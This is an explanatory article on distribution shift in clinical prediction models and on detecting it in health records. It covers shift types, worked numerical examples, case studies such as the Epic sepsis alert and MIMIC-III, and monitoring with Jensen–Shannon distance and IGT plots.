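# Distribution shift in medical AI and how to detect it from recorded clinical data

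## What is distribution shift in medical AI?

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift or data shift, is a difference between the data used to build a medical algorithm and the data it receives in use. For example, the patients may be older, the disease more common, the scanner newer or the treatment better than in the original data. The algorithm continues to make predictions in the same way, but they may be less accurate.

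In April 2020, for example, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) because it kept giving false alarms. The alert was made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the false alarms to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the hospital's mix of patients and, as a result, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

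### Training, testing and use

A clinical prediction model takes in facts about a patient, the input X, and returns a probability for some outcome Y, such as death in hospital. Developers fit the model to past records that contain both X and Y, adjusting its internal numbers until the probabilities match what happened as closely as possible. They hold back some of the records to estimate how well the model will do with other patients. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, did this with admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Their models predicted death in hospital from age, gender, ethnic group and the codes for each patient's diagnoses and procedures. For each year, they kept 20% of the data for testing. Of the other 80%, they used 70% to fit the model and 30% to choose its settings.

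The held-out patients are new to the model, but they come from the same hospital and the same year as the rest. To get from a good test result to good performance in use, one has to assume that the later data come from the same distribution as the training data. Machine-learning theory usually makes that assumption, and Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, point out that it fails in real clinical settings. A formula shows where it enters. Let f be the fitted model and L(f(x), y) the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome turns out to be y. The average penalty is

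R = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y),

with the sum running over every combination of input and outcome. After training, f no longer changes. P(x, y), the share of patients with each combination, is a fact about the hospital and can change at any time. A test result estimates R for the old P. With a new P the same model has a new R, which may be higher or lower.

This is why *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses data from the population that supplied the training records, from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. Even an external validation covers only the patients in it. Once a model is in routine use, the label (the recorded true outcome used to check a prediction) often arrives late or never. *Causality matters in medical imaging*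 (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that performance then becomes difficult or impossible to assess. This can lead to what *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for finding shifts, calls "silent failures", in which the model keeps making predictions without any warning that their statistical basis has gone.

### Measures of performance

A model can perform well in one respect and poorly in another. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They evaluated it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

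AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to. AUROC does not measure this kind of error. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would make nearly every woman look safe, but the AUROC would still be 0.91. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the score,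 but it also depends on how common the outcome is.

Calculating sensitivity and positive predictive value requires a risk threshold above which doctors act. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high-risk, and 414 of them had a malignant tumour. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

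Medical AI models usually perform worse on external data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on external datasets and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. It attributes most of the loss to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patients. Part of the apparent loss may come from overstated internal results. Developers often reuse a test set through many rounds of revision, and Castro and colleagues note that this makes the reported performance unrealistic.

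### Covariate, prior and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y).

The bar means "given". P(X) describes how common each type of patient is, and P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome for a patient of that type. P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(X|Y) describes the characteristics of patients with the outcome and of those without it. The usual names for shifts depend on which of these factors changes and which stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) helped to standardise these names.

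In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used in a younger group, where the relationship between findings and diagnosis is unchanged. In prior shift, also called label or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak, for example, many more people have the disease, but it presents the same way as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), as when a new guideline changes the diagnosis for patients with the same features. Some definitions of concept shift also require P(X) to stay the same. This simplifies the theory, but when a hospital changes its treatments, its patient population often changes too.

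An invented example illustrates the differences. Of 1,000 patients, 300 test positive for a blood marker. Of those 300, 120 (40%) die, as do 35 (5%) of the other 700, for a total of 155 deaths. A model fitted to these records predicts a 40% risk of death for a patient who tests positive and a 5% risk for one who tests negative.

Suppose first that the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, so that 500 of the 1,000 are positive, but the risk within each group stays the same. This is covariate shift. Deaths rise to 200 + 25 = 225, and the model's predictions also add up to 225.

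If the original 300 positives instead receive a new treatment that halves their mortality to 20%, deaths fall to 60 + 35 = 95. The model still predicts 155 deaths because the marker count, and so its input, is unchanged. This is an example of concept shift.

Prior shift would occur if deaths doubled to 310 while the mix of marker results stayed the same among those who died and among those who survived. In the original records, 120 of the 155 patients who died were positive (77%), as were 180 of the 845 survivors (21%). The same proportions now give 240 positives among the dead and about 147 among the 690 survivors. The risk for a positive patient is therefore 240 out of 387, or about 62%, and the risk for a negative patient has risen from 5% to about 11%. P(Y|X) changes even though the example doesn't assume it does, because Bayes' rule implies that if P(X|Y) stays fixed and death becomes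 more common, a positive result carries a higher risk of death.

The table shows how the unchanged model performs in each situation. Every positive patient counts as flagged, and a tie between two patients counts as half a correct ranking in the AUROC.

| | Original | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive patients | 300 | 500 | 300 | 387 |
| Deaths | 155 | 225 | 95 | 310 |
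| Deaths the model predicts | 155 | 225 | 155 | 185 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 89% | 63% | 77% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.144 | 0.093 | 0.174 |

The Brier score improves under concept shift, even though the model now predicts twice the true risk for every positive patient. It improves because deaths have become rarer, and rarer outcomes lead to lower Brier scores. A model that predicted the correct 20% risk for positive patients would have scored 0.081.

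Covariate shift changes the AUROC here and leaves calibration intact, while prior shift does the reverse. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that this pattern is general. AUROC depends on how predictions are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without it, and so on P(X|Y). Calibration compares predictions with P(Y|X). The paper links the pattern to whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. Prognosis mostly uses causes (age, cholesterol) to predict a later effect, so a different mix of patients means a different P(X), and AUROC should change while calibration holds. Diagnosis mostly uses effects (symptoms) to infer a cause, so a different mix means a different P(Y), and the expectation reverses. Both expectations assume that the mechanism linking cause to effect is the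 same in the two places, and stable calibration also requires a model that was well calibrated originally. In 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The literature does not always state these definitions consistently. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) states that prevalence shift preserves P(Y|X). That cannot be right if the disease still looks the same, as the 62% in the example shows. The paper's own method resamples the reference images to match a new disease frequency, which in effect holds P(X|Y) fixed.

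### Acquisition shift

Sometimes only the measurement changes, while the patients, the disease and the treatment stay the same. Castro and colleagues describe this by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. An image X is an imperfect measurement of Z, and acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z). Their example is a model trained on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. A change of laboratory assay similarly alters the measurement but not the patient.

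In the marker example, suppose the laboratory adopts a more sensitive assay, and 100 patients who tested negative on the old one now test positive. Their risk of death is 5%, the same as for other patients who tested negative on the old assay. There are now 400 positive patients, of whom 125 die, so the risk among positives drops from 40% to 31%. The model predicts 190 deaths, but the same 155 people die as before. The new assay has changed both P(X) and P(Y|X) without any change in the patients' health.

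Authors classify such cases differently. Roschewitz and colleagues count a change of scanner as covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences as a common cause of it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses different imaging equipment as an example of a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) unchanged. The assay example fits this description. It would be covariate shift only if a given reading carried the same risk whichever machine produced it, which is often not the case.

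The name given to a shift affects the choice of remedy. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, a standard correction for covariate shift. This barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient. The measurements needed to be calibrated instead. Butler and colleagues also judge that in healthcare several parts of P(X,Y) usually change together. The Michigan sepsis alert looks like such a case, because the pandemic changed both who was in hospital and what a fever meant.

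### Shifts over time and between hospitals

Distribution shift can occur between two hospitals or between two periods at one hospital. Guan and colleagues treat both as the same mathematical problem, a comparison of two samples. In practice, hospitals are often compared once, using fixed datasets, whereas detecting a shift over time requires repeatedly comparing recent data with an older reference. In their example, a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. If it does, the error will be present from the first day the model is used there.

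Testing a model at another site does not show how well it will perform in later years. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* uses the example of a model that reads retinal photographs. Even if the model passes a test on images from another hospital's camera, a test with similar patients from the same years can't establish how it will perform after later changes in treatment, coding or equipment.

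Changes over time also differ in pace. Life expectancy rises slowly over decades, whereas deaths from an infectious disease can fall steeply once an effective vaccine becomes available. The Boston records changed abruptly when the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes. Influenza is seasonal, so comparing January with July may show a shift every year, even if comparing one January with the next shows none.

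Gradual shifts can be harder to detect than sudden ones, which do more visible damage. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the models' ability to rank patients stayed roughly stable while their calibration worsened. Monitoring only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the decline in calibration.

### Known, expected and undetectable shifts

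Shifts in a given dataset can also be classed as known, expected or undetectable. This distinction comes from *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), which presents the STANDING Together consensus recommendations on health data. Under Recommendation 1.1f, those who compile a dataset should describe known or expected changes over time. According to its explanation, other shifts might not be detectable. A known shift has been established in the data, such as a rise in positive markers from 300 to 500. An expected shift is likely given clinical or operational knowledge, but the data do not yet show it. For example, the hospital may have adopted the new treatment, but with too few outcomes recorded so far to tell whether mortality fell. An undetectable shift cannot be found in the available records, either in principle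 or because there are too few of them. If the hospital records markers but not deaths after discharge, the treatment could halve those deaths and the dataset would look the same as before. Linking the records to a death register would make the change detectable.

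## How do changes in patients, care and record-keeping show up in clinical data?

Recommendation 1.1f sorts changes over time into three groups: those in the population, in medical practice, and in how staff and devices collect data. The table lists some typical causes and the expected trace of each in the data. Most of the causes come from the 14-question checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

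| Group | Change | Expected trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A city hospital takes over rural primary care practices | Different ages, addresses and coexisting diseases among inpatients |
| Population | After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms ask for the same test | More tests, with a larger share of normal results |
| Medical practice | Statins come into wide use | More statin prescriptions, and fewer heart attacks than an older model predicts |
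| Medical practice | A hospital adopts a new order set (a preset bundle of tests and drugs) | A jump in how often, or at what hour, staff order certain tests |
| Medical practice | Sepsis starts to pay better than other diagnoses | More sepsis codes, with no matching change in laboratory results |
| Data collection | A laboratory adopts a high-sensitivity test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases | More patients with detectable troponin, many at low levels |
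| Data collection | A software update changes the definition of a variable | Values that jump, or go missing, from one day to the next |
| Data collection | A radiology department replaces its scanner | Different brightness, contrast and noise in every later image |

The groups overlap. Alderman and colleagues count a new blood test as a change in care, but the checklist puts the troponin test under technology. A bigger difficulty in practice is that the same change in the data can have several possible causes. A rise in sepsis codes might come from an outbreak, a new payment rule or a new definition of sepsis, and it's impossible to tell which from the codes alone.

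### Changes in the patients

Some changes in the population are easy to recognise because the cause is recorded in the data. Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues (2020), in *EHRtemporalVariability*, examined 512,000 deaths between 2000 and 2012 in the mortality registry of Valencia, Spain. The causes of death followed a yearly cycle, but differed markedly from this pattern during influenza epidemics in a few months of 2002, 2005 and 2009.

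The University of Michigan's sepsis alert is harder to interpret. The hospital switched it off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) counted the Epic model's alerts at 24 hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare, a trade news site, daily alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2 (1.43/0.65).

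That large change in the model's output doesn't establish that the model had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which the chair of the hospital's AI committee co-wrote, attributes the change to dataset shift. The 24-hospital study gives dataset shift only as a possible cause and adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went on to intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been for people who really were deteriorating. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the share of alerts that proved correct before and after the pandemic began. Still, the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* advises treating a rise in alert volume as a reason to check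 for dataset shift, as well as a threat to overworked staff.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Positive predictive value was low, and performance varied widely between institutions.

### Changes in care and in definitions

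Statins, like the new treatment in the marker example, make the outcome rarer without changing most of a model's inputs. The shift therefore shows up in the recorded outcomes, which may take years for heart attacks.

Changes in financial incentives and rules can alter the records without altering anyone's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, cite research showing that new depression-related diagnoses rose greatly after clinics received financial incentives to screen for depression. Some of the newly diagnosed patients had presumably been depressed before the incentives began.

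Definitions of the outcome change too. The fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, created the single category of autism spectrum disorder. Sepsis has competing guidelines, so which patients count as having it varies between hospitals and over time. A 2009 update of the Spanish death certificate abruptly changed the recorded causes of death in Valencia. Deaths attributed to vague symptoms and abnormal findings fell, and those attributed to hypertensive disease rose. Sáez and colleagues detected the change even though the registry had retrospectively corrected the variable.

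A new definition of a disease makes a model harder to monitor because it changes the labels. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis under the old definition and a well-calibrated model predicts 100 cases. If only 60 of those patients meet a stricter new definition, the model appears to overpredict by two-thirds. This is a concept shift, even though the patients' health hasn't changed. The model needs correction only if doctors want to act on the new definition.

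### Why the act of recording carries information

A laboratory result exists only because someone ordered the test. Clinicians order tests when they are worried, so the order and its timing are both evidence about the patient.

Agniel and colleagues compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict survival. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, and 272 common laboratory tests. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random, then predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after the end of that year. One set of models used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Another used the hour and day the test was ordered and, if there was an earlier test of the same type, the time since that test. All the models also included age, sex and race.

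The presence of an order had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). An order was usually associated with a lower chance of survival, but for 22 tests, including some typical of routine check-ups, it was associated with a higher one. For 118 of the 174 tests in a separate comparison (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

White blood cell counts illustrate why the timing of a test can help predict survival. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order the test at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill. Part of the difference arises because early-morning tests mostly come from inpatients, but a difference remained after the researchers controlled for clinical setting.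 The study shows that timing is informative across a wide range of tests, but its models were deliberately simple, with one type of test each, so it doesn't imply that timing would outperform a full set of results.

Sicker patients also tend to have more recorded data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Including only patients with plenty of data therefore produces a sicker sample, and changing that rule between two versions of a dataset itself creates a shift.

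Hospital routines can create patterns in clinical data that look biological. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

A prediction model will use signs that clinicians already suspect a disease if they are among its inputs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the Epic sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when the evaluation used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. On this account, much of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

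### Clinical presence shift

When a doctor's decision to order a test helps predict a patient's outcome, a change in ordering habits can make a model's predictions inaccurate even if the patients stay the same. Suppose doctors order a test for 200 of 1,000 patients, the ones they worry about, and 40 of these (20%) die, along with 16 of the other 800 (2%). A model that uses only the presence of the test learns these two risks. The hospital then starts testing everyone on admission. Among 1,000 similar patients, 56 still die, but the model now assigns each patient a 20% risk and predicts 200 deaths.

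Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) named and formally defined this kind of change in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They distinguish the inputs that staff could have measured, X, from those they did measure, X\*. They also define O, the list of tests performed, and E, the time since the previous encounter. A clinical presence shift is a change in P(E,O) while P(X) and P(Y|X,E,O) stay the same. The model receives only X\*, and both P(X\*) and P(Y|X\*) may change, so the shift looks like covariate shift and concept shift together in the observed data.

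To study a real case, the researchers used the weekend as a natural experiment, meaning a change in conditions that they did not cause. They used data from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for 2001 to 2012. They compared 21 laboratory tests in the first 24 hours for 24,865 weekday admissions and 6,827 admissions between Friday evening and Sunday evening.

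Average glucose was almost identical in the weekday and weekend groups, at about 138, but the number of glucose tests per patient fell from 3.3 on weekdays to 2.5 at weekends. Blood acidity tests also fell, from 3.2 to 2.3, while calcium and magnesium tests became more frequent. Someone who checked only average glucose would have missed the difference in testing.

The researchers then trained survival models on weekday patients, tested them on weekend patients, and compared them with models trained on weekend patients. They drew equal numbers of patients for the two training sets so that size wouldn't distort the comparison. They measured performance with the C-index, which extends AUROC to survival times, and called the absolute difference between the two models' scores the transfer loss. For predictions seven days ahead, a neural network that ignored the timing of tests had a transfer loss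 of 0.032. The transfer loss was 0.015 for a network that received timing and missingness as extra inputs, and 0.014 for the researchers' own DeepJoint network, which also learned to predict which tests would come next and when.

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that, contrary to common belief, ignoring the observation process makes models less transferable. The evidence is suggestive at best. In the weekday-to-weekend test, the standard deviations of the transfer losses were between 0.011 and 0.017, about as large as the differences between methods. In the reverse test, a network that averaged results into hourly values, and so discarded their timing, had the same overall transfer loss as DeepJoint (0.004), although it ranked patients less well. Weekends also differed from weekdays in more than testing. Weekend patients died more often, 15.2% against 12.7%, and may well have been sicker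 on arrival.

### Changes in the record system

New software can change how every patient's data is recorded at once. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. The two systems used different codes for measurements, so heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. In a dataset with one column per code, the heart-rate column goes empty in 2008 and a new one begins, though nurses were measuring the same thing.

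Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, tested how changes in health records over time affected predictive models. This is hard to do with the public MIMIC-III files, because the curators protect privacy by shifting each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, so the researchers obtained restricted access to the real years. They used 181 laboratory and bedside measurements from the first 24 hours of each of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict death in intensive care. For each test year, they trained the models on all earlier years.

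With the raw codes, the AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. Experts then combined the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed one column, and the largest fall shrank to 0.06. For predicting a stay of more than three days, the corresponding falls were 0.10 and 0.03. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from the change of codes, not from changes in patients or treatment. Grouping the codes automatically by their descriptions worked less well than the experts' grouping, and retraining on the full history did not quickly restore the performance of most models that used raw codes.

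An ordinary random split, with all years mixed together, would have hidden much of this. Using the raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 with a random split, compared with an average of 0.76 when the test years came after the training years. The yearly AUROCs in that average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The same records show a smaller change in 2004, when one code for mean arterial blood pressure suddenly became more frequent. Sáez and colleagues found similar changes in other datasets. In a survey of 3.25 million US hospital discharges, the coding of patients' age changed in 2008. In the records of 12,000 children and young people with autism spectrum disorder at Boston Children's Hospital, diagnosis codes changed abruptly in October 2015, when US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, also shows this switch.

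The Boston Children's records contain another break, in October 1998, whose cause is unknown. Codes for general symptoms were used less often, while those for constipation, major depression and type 2 diabetes were used more. The code list had its yearly update that month, but the documented revisions had no apparent connection with the codes whose use changed. Sáez and colleagues suspect a change of system or protocol.

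A change of equipment may be less obvious in images than an empty column is in a table. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift* mentions a system for predicting hip fractures that relied on the scanner model and the technician who took the X-ray. A new scanner could change the system's predictions even if the images looked normal to a radiologist. Average brightness is easy to track, but a stable average doesn't rule out a change in finer details that a neural network uses.

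### Live data and the research copy

Even without new software, the data a model receives in daily use may differ from the data developers tested it on. Hospitals usually copy their records into a research database, and by the time researchers use them, staff have completed and corrected many entries. A model in daily use has only the records as they are that day, which may still be incomplete or contain errors.

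Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the effect of using a live data feed from the effect of time. Their University of Michigan model estimated each inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, then ran it live from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores. Afterwards they extracted the 26,864 stays from the live period again, this time from the research database. Comparing the two research extracts isolates the effect of time, and comparing the live and research versions of the 2020–21 data isolates the effect of the live feed.

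| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rose by 0.005 with time and fell by 0.016 with the live feed, a net loss of 0.011. Ötles and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the feed, which fits these estimates, but the 95% confidence interval for the net loss ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

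The Brier score, however, clearly worsened, from 0.163 to 0.186, and nearly all of the change was associated with the passage of time. Even 0.163 was a poor score. Fewer than 1% of patients developed the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.6% would have scored about 0.006. With so few infections, most of the increase must come from higher risk scores for pandemic-era patients who never became infected. The model still ranked patients about as well as before.

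The study also documents how the live feed differed from the research version of the data. Of the model's 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed between the two versions at least once, though only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The versions differed partly because doctors cancel or change medication orders after entering them, flags for abnormal laboratory results could arrive up to a day after the results, and the two pipelines translated hospital ward codes differently. In the first half of the live period, replacing only the medication histories with the research version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Some of these differences are programming faults that a hospital can fix. For others, the researchers recommend using inputs that change less after entry, such as the drugs nurses gave instead of the drugs doctors ordered.

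### Changes that the algorithm itself causes

Michigan's clinicians never saw the infection scores, so the scores could not influence their decisions. Once clinicians use an algorithm, its effects enter the records. A clinician may order a blood culture because of an alert, and the culture then appears in the data as a sign of clinical suspicion. Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that adopting prediction models can change what clinicians measure and when.

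Over-reliance on a model may also affect the labels used to train later ones. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift* cites a computer-aided system for reading mammograms. Radiologists came to rely on it too heavily and detected less disease themselves. If a hospital used those radiologists' readings as labels for its next model, it would train that model on some missed cancers labeled as healthy.

Alert settings also affect the recorded data. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute sepsis alerts to reduce the alert burden. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated this for version 2 of the Epic model in one regional health system, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay. Muting it also silences later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis,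 when a warning would have been most useful. A hospital that changed its muting period could therefore see a sudden change in its recorded alerts and their apparent accuracy, even if the model and the kind of patients stayed the same.

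## How can a dataset be searched for shifts over time and between hospitals?

If a hospital is known to have replaced its record system in 2008, developers can check for a shift around that date. Nobody was looking for the October 1998 break in the Boston Children's Hospital records, and its cause is still unknown. Sáez and colleagues found it with EHRtemporalVariability, their free package for the programming language R, which compares each month's records with those of every other month. The method requires no prediction model and, in its basic form, no outcomes, so developers can use it before building an algorithm.

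### From records to a heatmap

The first step is to divide the records into batches. EHRtemporalVariability can batch them by week, month or year, and uses months by default. To compare hospitals, an analyst puts each hospital's records in a separate batch. *Probabilistic change detection and visualization methods for the assessment of temporal stability* (Sáez, Pereira Rodrigues and colleagues, 2014) recommends batching by calendar period rather than by a fixed number of patients, because hospital activity varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the season. A batch of 1,000 consecutive patients might include two weekends in spring but only one in winter.

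The batches can also be copies of the same database that researchers extracted in different years. *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points* compares each hospital's diagnosis codes across such copies, using the 2023 copy as the reference.

The second step is to estimate the distribution of each batch. For a coded variable such as diagnosis, this is the share of records with each code. The study of database copies treats records without a valid code as a separate category, so a rise in missing codes also counts as a change. For a numerical variable such as age, EHRtemporalVariability divides the range into 100 intervals by default and smooths the result into a curve.

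A heatmap then shows the distributions side by side. Time runs along the horizontal axis, the values of the variable run along the vertical axis, and the colour of each cell shows how common that value was in that batch. The 2014 paper includes a heatmap of age for 2.5 million adults discharged from a sample of US hospitals between 2000 and 2009, divided into 120 monthly batches. In January 2008 the ages above 90 disappear, because the survey had started to record everyone aged 91 or over as 90. The share of patients aged about 55 grows slowly over the ten years. Patients aged about 30 become more common every summer, when more women give birth.

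### The Jensen–Shannon distance

A heatmap of diagnoses can have thousands of rows, too many to compare by eye. The third step therefore reduces the difference between two batches to a single number, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P and Q be the distributions of the two batches, and let M = ½(P + Q) be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

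KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) × log₂(P(i)/M(i)),

and the sum runs over every value i of the variable. The distance is the square root of the divergence.

Suppose that 50% of patients test positive for a marker in one month and 90% do in another. Then P = (0.5, 0.5), Q = (0.9, 0.1) and M = (0.7, 0.3), which gives

KL(P‖M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126

KL(Q‖M) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168.

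The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.147, and the distance is about 0.38.

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. It stays finite because it compares each batch with the average distribution M. The direct comparison, KL(P‖Q), becomes infinite if P contains a code that never occurs in Q, which happens whenever a hospital introduces a new code. The Jensen–Shannon distance also works for codes, which have no mean, and for distributions with several peaks, whose shape can change while the mean stays the same.

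The distance measures how much the records changed, which may have little to do with how much the patients changed. When Beth Israel Deaconess changed its record system, the distance between the old and new heart-rate codes was 1, the maximum. The covariate shift in the earlier marker example, where the share of positive patients rose from 30% to 50%, gives a distance of only 0.17.

### Placing the batches on a map

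Ten years of monthly batches contain 7,140 pairs of months. Multidimensional scaling turns this table of distances into a map, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from the distances between its towns. It chooses a position p for each batch so that the distances on the map match the Jensen–Shannon distances d as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ (‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of batches i and j. The result is an information geometric temporal (IGT) projection, or IGT plot. Information geometry is the branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points in a space.

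For example, suppose the share of positive patients is 30%, 40%, 50% and 90% in four successive months. The distances between neighbouring months are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.38. The distance from the first month to the third is 0.17, nearly the sum of the first two steps, so the first three points lie nearly in a straight line. The fourth lies well apart from them, which shows a trend followed by a sudden break. If the share had instead alternated between 30% in summer and 40% in winter, the points would have alternated between two positions.

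| Pattern | On the heatmap | On the IGT plot |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Colours change gradually | Points follow one another along a line or curve |
| Sudden break | Colours change from one column to the next | A gap between two runs of points |
| Season | The same change returns every year | Loops, or winter and summer months on opposite sides |
| Separate periods | Blocks of similar columns | Clusters of points |
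| Outlier month | One odd column | One point far from the others |

Only the distances between points on the map matter, and the axes have no clinical meaning of their own. EHRtemporalVariability can colour monthly points by time of year to make seasons easier to see, and it can draw a smooth curve through the points in date order. Sáez and colleagues use both aids in the package guide to read a map of the main diagnoses in the US discharge survey. The map shows a trend along one axis over the whole period, with seasonal variation across it. It also shows a clear gap between 2007 and 2008 and a smaller one between 2004 and 2005. Sáez and colleagues suggest changes in the participating hospitals and the yearly revision of the diagnosis codes as possible causes, but they don't establish either.

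Looking at one variable at a time can miss a change in how variables are related. The 2014 paper demonstrates this with an artificial change to the US discharge records. From month 20 onwards, the researchers relabelled some men as women and the same number of women as men. The proportions of men and women and the distribution of ages stayed the same, but the joint distribution of age and sex changed. On the map of that joint distribution, the months before and after the relabelling formed separate groups.

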